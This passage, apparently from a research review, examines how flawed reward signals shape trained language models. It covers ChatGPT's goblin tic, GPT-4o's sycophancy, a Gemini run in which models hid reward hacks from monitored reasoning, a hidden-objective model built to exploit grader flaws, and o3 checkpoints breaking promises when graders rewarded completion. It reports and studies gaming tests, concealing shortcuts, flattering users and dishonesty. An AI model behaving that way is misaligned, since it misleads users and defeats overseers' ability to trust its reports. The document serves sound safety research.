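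None of these remedies makes the reward model correct, and some may only replace one bias with another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and Kochenderfer, 2026) argues that correcting one bias can shift optimisation towards another that is correlated with it.

### What stays in the checkpoint

Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning have similar overoptimization curves, but best-of-n sampling doesn't change the policy's weights. The reward model only selects among the policy's answers, so removing it also removes the errors it caused, unless someone has used the selected answers as training data. Reinforcement learning and DPO do change the weights, so the damage remains in the checkpoint, the saved copy of the policy that the developer ships, even if the reward model is deleted.

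The amount of damage depends on which checkpoint is deployed. In the worked example, the policies at a KL of 106 and 786 come from the same run and were trained against the same reward model, with the same errors. The policy at 106 is far better than the starting model, while the one at 786 is no better. Someone who audited only the reward model could not tell the two policies apart.

The checkpoint with the highest gold score also carries marks of the reward model. At that point, further training does as much harm through the proxy's errors as good through what the proxy gets right, and the proxy score is usually already well above the gold score. The policy can already be writing longer answers than anyone wants, and its average gold score doesn't show which habits it has picked up.

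Showing a lasting mark by the strict definition would require repeating the run with the error removed, for instance by training the same policy directly on the gold model's scores. The experiments described here don't report that comparison, though the AlpacaFarm results come closest. Plain reinforcement learning took the smaller Qwen policy from 37.8% down to 26.9%, which accurate rewards from the proxy could hardly have done. Training with the same proxy but giving less weight to its least reliable judgements raised the policy to 48.6% instead. Most of the loss therefore came from errors in the reward signal, and it remained when Ono and colleagues tested the finished policy without the proxy.

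## Have flawed reward signals left marks on released models?

The experiments on overoptimization used small policies and a gold model in place of people. OpenAI and Google have described flawed rewards in their own training. Two cases reached the public, one in which ChatGPT models kept mentioning goblins and one in which an update to GPT-4o flattered users. Google's case comes from a small experimental run in which a model increasingly left its shortcuts out of its written reasoning. The cases differ a good deal in how well they rule out other explanations, such as the prompt, the training data or users' habits.

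### ChatGPT's goblins

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the model use "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found this very alarming at the time.

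Mentions of the creatures became more common still with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where they appeared. Nerdy, one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT, accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The word was therefore about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it.

That concentration alone doesn't show that a reward was the cause. The personality's system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message, called for it to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. People who choose a nerdy assistant may also ask more questions about fantasy games. To look for a cause in training, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality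 stood out immediately. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, it tended to score the outputs with these words higher. OpenAI could make this comparison only because it still had the training outputs and their scores.

The comparison holds the task fixed and involves no users, so users' interests and differences between tasks can't explain the gap in scores. But it doesn't show that the word itself raised the score. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and OpenAI had designed the reward to favour playfulness. The policy could learn to use the word in either case, because a high score for a whole answer also reinforces words that didn't contribute to it.

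### How the habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but goblins also appeared without it. To find out why, OpenAI tracked how often the policy mentioned the creatures during training, with and without the prompt. As mentions increased with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it.

A policy could come to behave this way if training raised the logit of "goblin" by the same amount in every context. A logit is the number a language model gives each candidate token, and the token's odds grow with the exponential of that number. Raising the logit by δ therefore multiplies the word's odds by e^δ. Suppose the word starts at 78 uses per 10,000 opportunities with the Nerdy prompt and 1 per 10,000 without it. With δ = 1, the rates rise to about 209 and 2.7, each an increase by a factor of roughly 2.7. The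 change inside OpenAI's model was probably less uniform, but the nearly equal proportional increases fit a general change in vocabulary better than a habit the policy had learned to reserve for one personality.

The habit could also spread through supervised fine-tuning, or training on example answers, when a policy wrote those answers. In OpenAI's description, the reward favours a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contain the tic, and the policy starts to write it more often. When those answers become fine-tuning examples, the model produces the tic even more. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data turned up many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

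OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures, and it filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It launched without the Nerdy personality and still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had. Employees noticed as soon as they tried the model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the question (The Decoder, *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*). The instruction hid the habit without removing it from the weights, and OpenAI published a command that strips out the instruction for users who wanted the model to mention goblins again.

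GPT-5.4 helps to separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the policy. It mentioned goblins less often in mid-March, which OpenAI attributes to the withdrawal of the Nerdy personality. So the counts from ChatGPT partly reflected how many people were using that prompt. Use of the prompt can't explain the increase in GPT-5.5, which never had the personality.

OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 acquired the habit from the fine-tuning data alone or whether its own reinforcement learning still included the faulty reward. If the data was enough, a laboratory can train its next model without a bad grader and still get the behaviour that the grader encouraged.

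OpenAI also gives no absolute rates. An increase of 175% could take a word from one answer in a million to 2.75 in a million, or from one in a hundred to 2.75 in a hundred, and only the second would bother many users. The 76.2% figure is the share of datasets in which creature words scored higher, and OpenAI doesn't say how much higher. It also doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward came from a trained reward model, a language model acting as judge or something else.

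The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of a controlled retraining run with the same data and settings but without the faulty reward. A later model that mentioned goblins less often wouldn't isolate the reward's effect, because OpenAI changed the reward and filtered the data as part of the same repair. Still, the evidence linking the policy's behaviour to its grader is quite strong. The reward favoured the creature words on matched tasks, and during training the words spread to prompts where that reward didn't apply. OpenAI also considered a general internet trend as an explanation, but such a trend should have spread the words more evenly across personalities.

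### Why filtering the data may not be enough

OpenAI's repair relied partly on removing examples with creature words. Experiments in Google DeepMind's *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail* give some reason to doubt that this kind of filter works well. The researchers studied odd traits of Gemini 3 Flash, including tendencies to doubt that the year is 2026 and to blackmail someone in a highly contrived test scenario. They fine-tuned the pretrained-only version of the model on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo, an open model, and varied which model had written the answers.

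The fine-tuned model showed both traits when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers. The traits did not persist with Olmo's original answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The researchers also tried answers by Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, and the fine-tuned model's scores broadly followed those of whichever model had written the answers. The prompts were the same throughout, so the difference had to come from the answers.

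The researchers then looked for the examples responsible. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, one of the answers mentioned a date. When they used Olmo's answers for those prompts and Gemini's for the rest, the confusion about dates went away. Deleting the 734 prompts instead hardly changed it. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play. Replacing the answers works better because it trains the model on different behaviour, whereas after deletion the model generalises from the remaining data, which still comes from the same teacher.

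For the goblins, this suggests that a filter on creature words might not remove the whimsical manner that produces them, and that plainly written answers to the same prompts might work better. This is a guess, since nobody has reported the experiment for a verbal tic. Traits also spread in different ways, and a tendency to express distress after repeated criticism barely depended on which model wrote the answers.

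Filtering is even less likely to stop what researchers call subliminal learning. In experiments described by Import AI (2025), a teacher model with some trait generated data unrelated to that trait, and a student trained on the data still acquired the trait. This happened only when the teacher and student came from the same base model. The Google DeepMind researchers doubt that subliminal learning explains their own results, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights. A company would meet the condition if it fine-tuned a model on the outputs of a predecessor built on the same base.

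These experiments show how a trait can pass from one model's outputs into the next model. They don't show where Gemini 3.1 Pro got its traits, which may not have come from a reward. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compared two Gemini models that had only supervised fine-tuning after pretraining with their production versions, which had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The two kinds of model behaved remarkably alike on tests of refusals, misalignment and cheating at coding tasks, and on 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The final round of reinforcement learning therefore seems to have added little to the traits that the tests measured in these models. The researchers warn against extending the finding to other companies' models. A flawed grader may still have influenced the Gemini models indirectly, by shaping the earlier model that wrote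 the fine-tuning answers.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt in response. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about a day.

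OpenAI explained the problem in two posts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* followed on 2 May 2025. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

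An invented example shows how this could happen even if each change looked harmless by itself. Suppose the primary signal takes 1 point off a flattering answer and the thumbs signal adds 2 points. If the thumbs signal has a share w of the total weight, the net reward for flattery is

$$-(1-w) + 2w = 3w - 1.$$

The result is −0.4 with w = 0.2, so training still discourages flattery, but it rises to +0.2 with w = 0.4, and training then encourages it. Two adjustments that each shift a fifth of the weight could therefore pass separate tests but encourage flattery when combined. Under the formula for the optimal policy, with β = 0.1, the odds of a flattering answer would be about one fiftieth of their starting value at w = 0.2 and about seven times their starting value at w = 0.4. OpenAI tests many small adjustments independently before combining them, although it also evaluates the combined model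 before launch.

That evaluation missed the problem. The offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but sycophancy was not on their list of things to look for, and some were more worried about its tone and style. None of the tests that OpenAI required for deployment measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable offline and A/B results more weight than the expert testers' impressions.

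The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this error. It relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it largely measured whether people approved of the answers, which the new reward signal also measured. If people approve of flattery, a flattering model scores well both in training and in the test before release.

The rollback is the best evidence that the update caused the problem. Much the same people used ChatGPT before, during and after the update, so a sudden change in their habits is an unlikely explanation. It is much less certain which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that each of the changes may have contributed. It doesn't report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, or with that signal as the only change. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had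 no evidence of a broad effect. The case is therefore strong evidence that the new version of the model caused the behaviour, but only moderate evidence that its rewards did.

This case is also weaker evidence about discarded networks than it may seem. Users don't rate the answers that a policy writes during reinforcement learning, so OpenAI needed a way to predict their ratings. It most likely used a trained reward model, though it doesn't describe one. Even a reward model that predicted the ratings perfectly could train the policy to flatter, because the mistake was to treat approval as a sign of quality. Training the policy directly on the ratings might have had much the same result.

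### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of reward hacking. In one of Google's training runs, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise written reasoning. The details come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) reproduces in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and had no part in any production model, so it left no mark on anything Google released. It is still useful because it includes a comparison that both of OpenAI's cases lack.

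Under the penalty, language associated with hacking became 61% less frequent during the run, but features of the solutions that are typical of reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of what changed. Of every 100 hacks at the start, about 11 were silent and 89 were open. If the total then grew by 26%, there were 126 at the end, about 46 of them silent and 80 open. Silent hacks quadrupled, while open ones fell by about a tenth. Hacking language fell far more, by 61%, so the model probably also said less, or used vaguer words, when it did mention a hack. The estimate is rough because Google may have used different methods to detect hacks and to count the silent ones.

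A policy can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut or by leaving it out of its reasoning. The second is more likely as long as the shortcut still earns reward, because giving up the shortcut loses that reward, while omitting a few words from the reasoning usually loses none.

In a comparable run where Google removed the grader's access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking at a roughly constant rate throughout training. The silence about hacking in the other run is therefore unlikely to be an ordinary effect of long training. This is firmer evidence on that point than either of OpenAI's cases provides, although it rests on two small runs that were similar but not identical. The comparison is weaker evidence about what caused the 26% rise in hack-like solutions, because a policy can learn more shortcuts from any reward that fails to catch them, whether or not its reasoning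 is penalized.

This happened because Google applied the penalty to the wrong text, and it didn't require any network to misjudge anything. The mistake also occurs outside experiments. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic exposed about 8% of reasoning traces to the reward function while training models it later released.

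### No case traced to a critic

All three cases concern rewards, and neither OpenAI nor Google mentions a critic in its explanation. This is only weak evidence that critics are harmless, because the investigators were looking at rewards.

OpenAI's audit of the goblins compared the scores of answers with creature words to the scores of answers without them, so it could have missed an effect caused by a critic. Suppose the scores had been equal, but a critic had predicted too little reward just before the word "goblin" appeared. The advantage at that token would have been too high, and training would have made the word more common, but the audit would have found no difference in reward.

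To find an error of that kind, investigators would have to examine the updates themselves. Apollo Research has begun to develop more exact tools for explaining what happens in reinforcement learning. Its paper *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. According to the paper, people still mostly answer that question with qualitative arguments.

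## Does the policy learn to pursue whatever its grader rewards?

The goblins in ChatGPT were a fixed habit of using certain words more because a reward favoured them. A policy trained with many different graders might also learn something more general, which is to work out what a grader rewards and then do it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking, meaning that a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. "Belief" here means only information that the model has picked up and acts on.

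A specific habit and a general disposition to do whatever graders reward can look the same during training. Suppose a reward model overrates recipes that contain chocolate. One policy adds chocolate because doing so has raised its scores. Another adds it because it has learned that the reward model gives chocolate recipes higher scores. Both then train on an article reporting that reward models also overrate poems with an extra verse. The first policy writes poems as before, while the second starts adding verses, although no grader has rewarded it for doing so. The second policy would do this even if the article were wrong and no reward model overrated extra verses.

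High reward alone doesn't show that a policy has learned to pursue whatever its grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues mention an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to circle and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race. It exploited its reward without representing a grader. Researchers have to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes to find reward-seeking.

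### A model built to exploit reward models

In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, deliberately built a model that pursues whatever its grader rewards. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, on 522,670 invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The documents claimed that reward models across the industry shared 52 flaws, such as overrating recipes with chocolate and penalising advice to see a doctor. They also stressed that users did not share these preferences. On multiple-choice questions about the material, the average probability the model assigned to the correct answer rose from 42% to 90%.

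The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the flaws, first by fine-tuning it on about 74,000 example answers and then with 100 steps of reinforcement learning. They held out the other five, including preferences for colour words in Spanish answers and for poems that end with extra verses about the poem itself. To avoid teaching these directly, they removed fine-tuning examples where a held-out flaw could have applied. The reinforcement learning also penalised any mention of reward-model flaws, so that the model would hide its objective.

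The table shows how often the model exploited a flaw when it had the opportunity.

| Stage of training | 47 trained flaws | 5 held-out flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After fine-tuning | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

Without the documents, the rest of the training raised exploitation of the held-out flaws only from 17% to 20%. Most of the increase to 45% therefore depended on what the model had read about reward models.

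A few examples that exploited held-out flaws got past the filter into the fine-tuning data. The researchers therefore tried reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning, and exploitation of the held-out flaws still rose. But reinforcement learning could reward an answer that exploited a trained flaw and a held-out one together, so this version didn't fully keep the held-out flaws out of training either.

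Another test used preferences that appeared nowhere in training. The researchers gave the model several news articles, one of which described a newly discovered preference, such as a fondness for blocks of code, and asked about a different article. As training went on, the model became more likely to adopt the preference when the article attributed it to reward models than when it attributed it to mathematicians or academic reviewers. A model that had never seen the invented documents also showed some increase, which the researchers could not explain.

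The study shows that a policy *can* acquire a general disposition of this kind. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary training produces one, because the researchers designed both the documents and the rewards to produce it. They also simulated the flawed reward model, using another language model to detect each exploited flaw. They left real reward models out of the reward because those penalise these behaviours.

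### Four teams try to find the objective

Marks and colleagues then gave the model to four teams who knew nothing about its objective. Each team was to explain why the model added verses to its poems and list other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams had the model's weights and samples of its training data, and all three succeeded.

The fastest team needed 90 minutes of one researcher's time. That researcher used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activations into features that people can interpret, and found a feature that was active on text about reward-model flaws. A second team with the same tools took 31 researcher-hours. The third team agreed not to use them and took 10 researcher-hours. It searched the data for a made-up name it had noticed in a training example, and it had also got the model to mention reward models by writing the start of the model's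 answers. All three teams found the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the pretraining documents they received.

The fourth team could only send the model prompts. It spent more than 70 researcher-hours, never found the objective, and identified fewer than 15% of the related behaviours. The team could not rule out from the outputs alone that someone had trained the model to show each odd behaviour directly. Access to the training data would have helped, because the data contained no examples of some of those behaviours.

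A real investigation would probably be harder, even with the data. The invented documents explicitly described the flaws the model was exploiting, and the researchers later found that a simple semantic search could have located these documents. If a model learned the disposition through ordinary reinforcement learning, there might be no such documents.

### The replication

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, with the same documents but with DPO instead of reinforcement learning. For each prompt, they paired the two answers that exploited the most flaws with the two that exploited the fewest, and trained the model to prefer the ones that exploited more. The model then exploited both the trained flaws and the five held-out ones more often.

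Plain fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers, by contrast, made the model exploit the held-out flaws less often than before, though it exploited the trained flaws more often. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their data filter may be responsible. If it missed some examples where the answer could have exploited a held-out flaw but didn't, such as an ordinary poem with no added verses, fine-tuning would teach the model to write ordinary poems. DPO learns from the difference between two answers, so a pair in which neither has added verses teaches the model little about them.

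So the comparison may reflect the effect of the filter more than that of DPO. Plain fine-tuning doesn't always prevent this kind of generalisation, since in the original study it raised exploitation of the held-out flaws from 20% to 34%.

The replication was weaker for flaws described only in the prompt. Llama adopted a preference slightly more often when an article attributed it to reward models, but the confidence intervals largely overlapped. For Haiku, the corresponding difference had grown by 11 percentage points over training. Llama had learned to act on claims about reward models in its training documents, but hardly on those in a prompt, so its disposition was less general than Haiku's.

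### Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for reward-seeking in a model that nobody had trained to seek reward. They studied checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

Telling a model in the prompt what its grader likes sometimes reveals whether the model pursues reward. OpenAI's blog summary of *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) describes a user who asks for a random odd number, with a stray block of metadata indicating that a grader rewards even ones. A late o3 checkpoint answered 4. But models often suspect a test, and one reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward it for doing so. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs by fine-tuning them on invented documents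 that described what graders and other parties preferred, but never showed a model acting on those preferences.

Early experiments described one party's preference at a time. They failed because a model could infer that another party shared that preference. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that EU law required list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python. It inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law, so it used list comprehensions. A model that learns what a grader rewards might similarly infer that users want it.

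To prevent this, the researchers set two parties against each other. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers some feature f and another party prefers the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. With R for the share of outputs that have the feature, G for the grader and D for the other party, the measure is

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

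A positive gap means the model favors the grader's preference. A fixed habit does not add to this gap. If an old reward had taught a policy to use list comprehensions 70% of the time regardless of what anyone prefers, both copies would do so and the gap would be zero. A policy could therefore carry many marks of its reward model and still show no reward-seeking on this measure.

As a check, the researchers trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, though less than the original model had.

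### What happened during o3's training

The researchers applied the measure to four o3 checkpoints, from early to late in the run. They used three coding style choices with no right answer: list comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. The four parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. To cover six pairs of parties, three style choices and two directions, they fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint.

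The gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoint against all three other parties, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks. The estimated probability of an increase was above 99.9% in each case. The gaps among the other three parties changed comparatively little. Those gaps should have grown too if the later checkpoints had simply become more responsive to any authority in the documents.

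The increase was clear on short Python problems, but on more realistic programming exercises the probability of an increase was only 60% to 81%, depending on which other party the grader was compared with. On tasks that combined code with an ethical dilemma, the grader's advantage over users had probably shrunk.

A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, and then could not finish its task without it.

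| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewards completion multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. The gap also grew from small to large between the two checkpoints on a second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

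The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it had seen any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewards completion hardly changed its behaviour. Nearly all of the difference came from the other copy, which became much more honest after learning that the grader rewards honesty, even though its documents said that the leadership wanted the task finished.

Højmark and colleagues also considered more mundane explanations for the trend. Late checkpoints mention the invented documents more often in their reasoning, which could make them respond more strongly. When the researchers counted only answers whose reasoning stated the preferences correctly, the grader's advantage still grew. But few answers from the early checkpoint met that condition, at most 1.1% on each of ten sets of tasks. Differences in the length of the reasoning didn't explain the trend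 either. The researchers have not yet set the grader against an authority closer to programming, such as Python's official style guide, which would test whether the late checkpoints simply associate graders with code.

The trend also comes from a single training run. It is good evidence that reinforcement learning made *this* model more reward-seeking on these tasks, but other runs could differ.

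### Whether a flawed grader makes it worse

A perfectly accurate grader could also teach a policy to take graders into account. Reward-seeking is therefore not necessarily a mark left by a grader's errors, although errors may strengthen it.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks with unit tests that the models could edit. The training rewarded any solution that passed, and both models learned to alter the tests. Højmark and colleagues then measured how far each model's use of list comprehensions followed the grader. For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points before Redwood's training and 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15.

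The comparison is between models with and without the extra training, so some of the increase may come from reinforcement learning in general. To isolate the effect of the flaw, someone would have to train another copy on the same tasks with tests it could not edit.

The flawed tests accepted solutions that had altered the tests themselves. The measured increase was in how closely the model's coding style matched what a grader supposedly rewarded, so even if the flaw caused all of it, the model would not be copying the grader's error. Fixing the tests afterwards would not undo the increase. A particular reward model's scoring errors could persist in this way only if the policy had somehow learned what that reward model scored highly. The o3 study did not test for such knowledge, and its documents supplied the model's beliefs about what graders reward.

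### Could the models just be following instructions?

Developers build graders to reward the behavior they want, so what a grader rewards is usually good evidence of what its developers want. A model that does what its grader rewards might just be trying to follow instructions that its developers never stated.

A reasonable objection to the hidden-objective study is that Anthropic's researchers trained the model to exploit 47 flaws, so it could have inferred that they wanted it to exploit the other five as well. The training documents described the flaws as errors that users disliked, but the training still rewarded the model for exploiting them.

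The o3 study is less open to the objection, because its documents state that users or OpenAI's leadership want the opposite of what the grader rewards. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasoned that its code would fail the tests if it kept its promise, so it broke the promise. The researchers selected this transcript, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning is.

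However, a model could treat the grader as the better guide to what the company wants. When a company asks for honesty but rewards finished tasks, people often go by the rewards. One could distinguish this from reward-seeking by adding documents in which the company's leadership says that the grader is faulty and will soon be replaced. A model trying to infer what the company wants should then stop following the grader. Højmark and colleagues do not report such a test. Either way, the late checkpoint did something it had learned its developer opposed, so the objection changes the explanation more than the practical concern.

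The measure also can't show *why* a model follows its grader. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* rates some other motives about as plausible as a desire for reward. For instance, a model might want training to reinforce each of its actions, or want to be deployed regardless of the reward it gets. All of these motives could produce a gap in the grader's favour, but could lead to different behaviour when no grader is present.

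### What is left after safety training

The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so the released model could be less reward-seeking. A commenter on the researchers' LessWrong post, *Measuring Reward Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, expected safety training to make the model follow the leadership's preferences more often.

Højmark and colleagues explain why safety training might not make a policy less dependent on its grader. When a grader rewards the intended behaviour, an aligned policy and a reward-seeking one give the same answers, so training has nothing to correct. In the broken-promise test, the two late copies' rates of broken promises differed by 78 points because the copies had learned different things about the grader. Safety training could produce the same improvement by teaching the model that graders now reward honesty, while leaving it just as dependent on the grader.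 Højmark and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, in which alignment training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested the effect of later safety training more directly in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They trained a model in coding environments from Anthropic's real training, where it learned to exploit the graders. Its misalignment went well beyond cheating on code and included attempts at sabotage. Standard safety training with chat-like prompts then made it behave well on chat-like tests, but it remained misaligned on agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools and takes many steps. More varied safety training worked better. The misalignment that persisted grew out of the cheating, but it was broader misbehaviour, which is different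 from sensitivity to a grader's preferences.

Released models provide some evidence too. The original gpt-oss-120b showed the 33-point gap in the grader's favour before Redwood trained it further, though the LessWrong commenter points out that it had already been through safety training. This figure is less reliable than the trend in o3, because the documents about the grader may have been more convincing than those about the other parties. Such a difference would affect a single measurement but would largely cancel in a comparison between checkpoints.

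Anthropic looked inside Claude Fable 5 for signs that it was aware of being graded. The same commenter quotes the results from the model's system card, Anthropic's report on its testing. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of grader awareness, it showed some rewarded behaviours less often and earned less reward in training environments. These behaviours were mostly superficial habits of style and presentation, and the researchers saw no serious increase in misalignment. The representations were also less active in deployment than in the relevant training environments.

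## Do a critic's errors end up in the policy?

A critic influences the policy less directly than a reward model does, because it predicts rewards instead of assigning them. If the critic and the policy share no layers, a wrong prediction can reach the policy only through the advantage. One setting in the training code largely determines whether the error pushes the policy in a wrong direction or just slows learning.

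### How a wrong prediction reaches the policy

PPO usually calculates advantages by generalized advantage estimation. Write s_t for the text before token t, r_t for any reward that follows the token, and V̂ for the critic's prediction. The surprise at each token is the reward plus the new prediction, minus the old prediction:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

The advantage estimate adds up the surprises from that token onwards, with less and less weight on later ones:

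$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less, but language-model developers usually set it to 1. The mixing parameter λ ranges from 0 to 1. At λ = 0, the estimate uses only the surprise at the token itself. At λ = 1 and γ = 1, the critic's later predictions cancel, leaving the reward the answer earned minus V̂(s_t). Lowering λ makes the estimate depend less on luck later in the answer and more on the critic.

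Now suppose the critic is wrong by e(s), so that V̂(s) = V(s) + e(s). Substituting this into the sum changes the estimate by

$$\sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \big[\gamma\, e(s_{t+l+1}) - e(s_{t+l})\big].$$

Every state after s_t appears twice, once with weight γ(γλ)^l and once with weight −(γλ)^(l+1). Collecting these terms gives

$$\hat A_t - \hat A_t^{\text{exact}} = -\,e(s_t) \;+\; \gamma(1-\lambda)\sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, e(s_{t+l+1}).$$

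The error e(s_t) depends only on the text before the next token, so it is the same whichever token the policy picks. Suppose two tokens are equally likely, and one leads to a correct answer 60% of the time and the other 40%. The right prediction is then 0.5, and the average advantages are +0.1 and −0.1. If the critic predicts 0.9, then at λ = 1 the averages become −0.3 and −0.5. Training now pushes both tokens down, but their probabilities must add up to 1, so only the gap between the advantages matters, and it is still 0.2. The individual updates are noisier, so the policy needs about two-thirds more samples to learn the gap equally well. The error cancels exactly only in a plain update. PPO's clipping depends on the sign of the advantage, which makes the cancellation somewhat inexact.

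Errors in the later predictions can bias the update, because different tokens lead to different texts. With γ = 1 and an error of 0.2 at the next state only, the bias is (1 − λ) × 0.2, which is 0.2 at λ = 0, 0.01 at λ = 0.95 and zero at λ = 1. In the example, an overestimate of 0.2 after the weaker token would, at λ = 0, raise its average advantage from −0.1 to +0.1, making the two tokens look equally good.

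Even with a setting of 0.95, the bias can be much larger than 0.01 when an error lasts for many tokens. If a critic overrates everything that follows some phrase by 0.2, the errors add up to a bias of 0.2 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ) after n tokens. The bias is about 0.1 after 14 tokens and almost 0.2 after 100.

This also narrows down how a critic could have encouraged ChatGPT to mention goblins. If the critic predicted too low a value just before "goblin", it would raise the word's advantage whenever the policy wrote it, but it would also raise the advantage of every alternative, so the effect would average out. The critic could systematically favour the word only if it overrated the text that came after it and λ was below 1.

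### Critics that can hardly rank the next step

Kazemnejad and colleagues measured a critic's errors. They trained DeepSeekMath 7B with PPO on competition mathematics, stopped its solutions at intermediate steps, and had the policy finish each one 256 times. They treated the share of correct endings as the true value of that step. By the end of training, 65% of the critic's predictions were within 0.05 of the true value. Their own method, VinePPO, drops the critic and estimates each value from fresh continuations, nine by default. Its estimates were within 0.05 of the true value for 70% to 90% of steps throughout training.

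Easy cases probably account for much of both figures. An estimate from nine continuations can be 4/9 or 5/9 but can't fall within 0.05 of one half, so most of the steps must have had true values near 0 or 1.

In a harder test, the researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the best one its highest prediction. For most of training, the critic did little better than chance, even though it looked good by the usual measure, explained variance, which was between 0.7 and 0.9.

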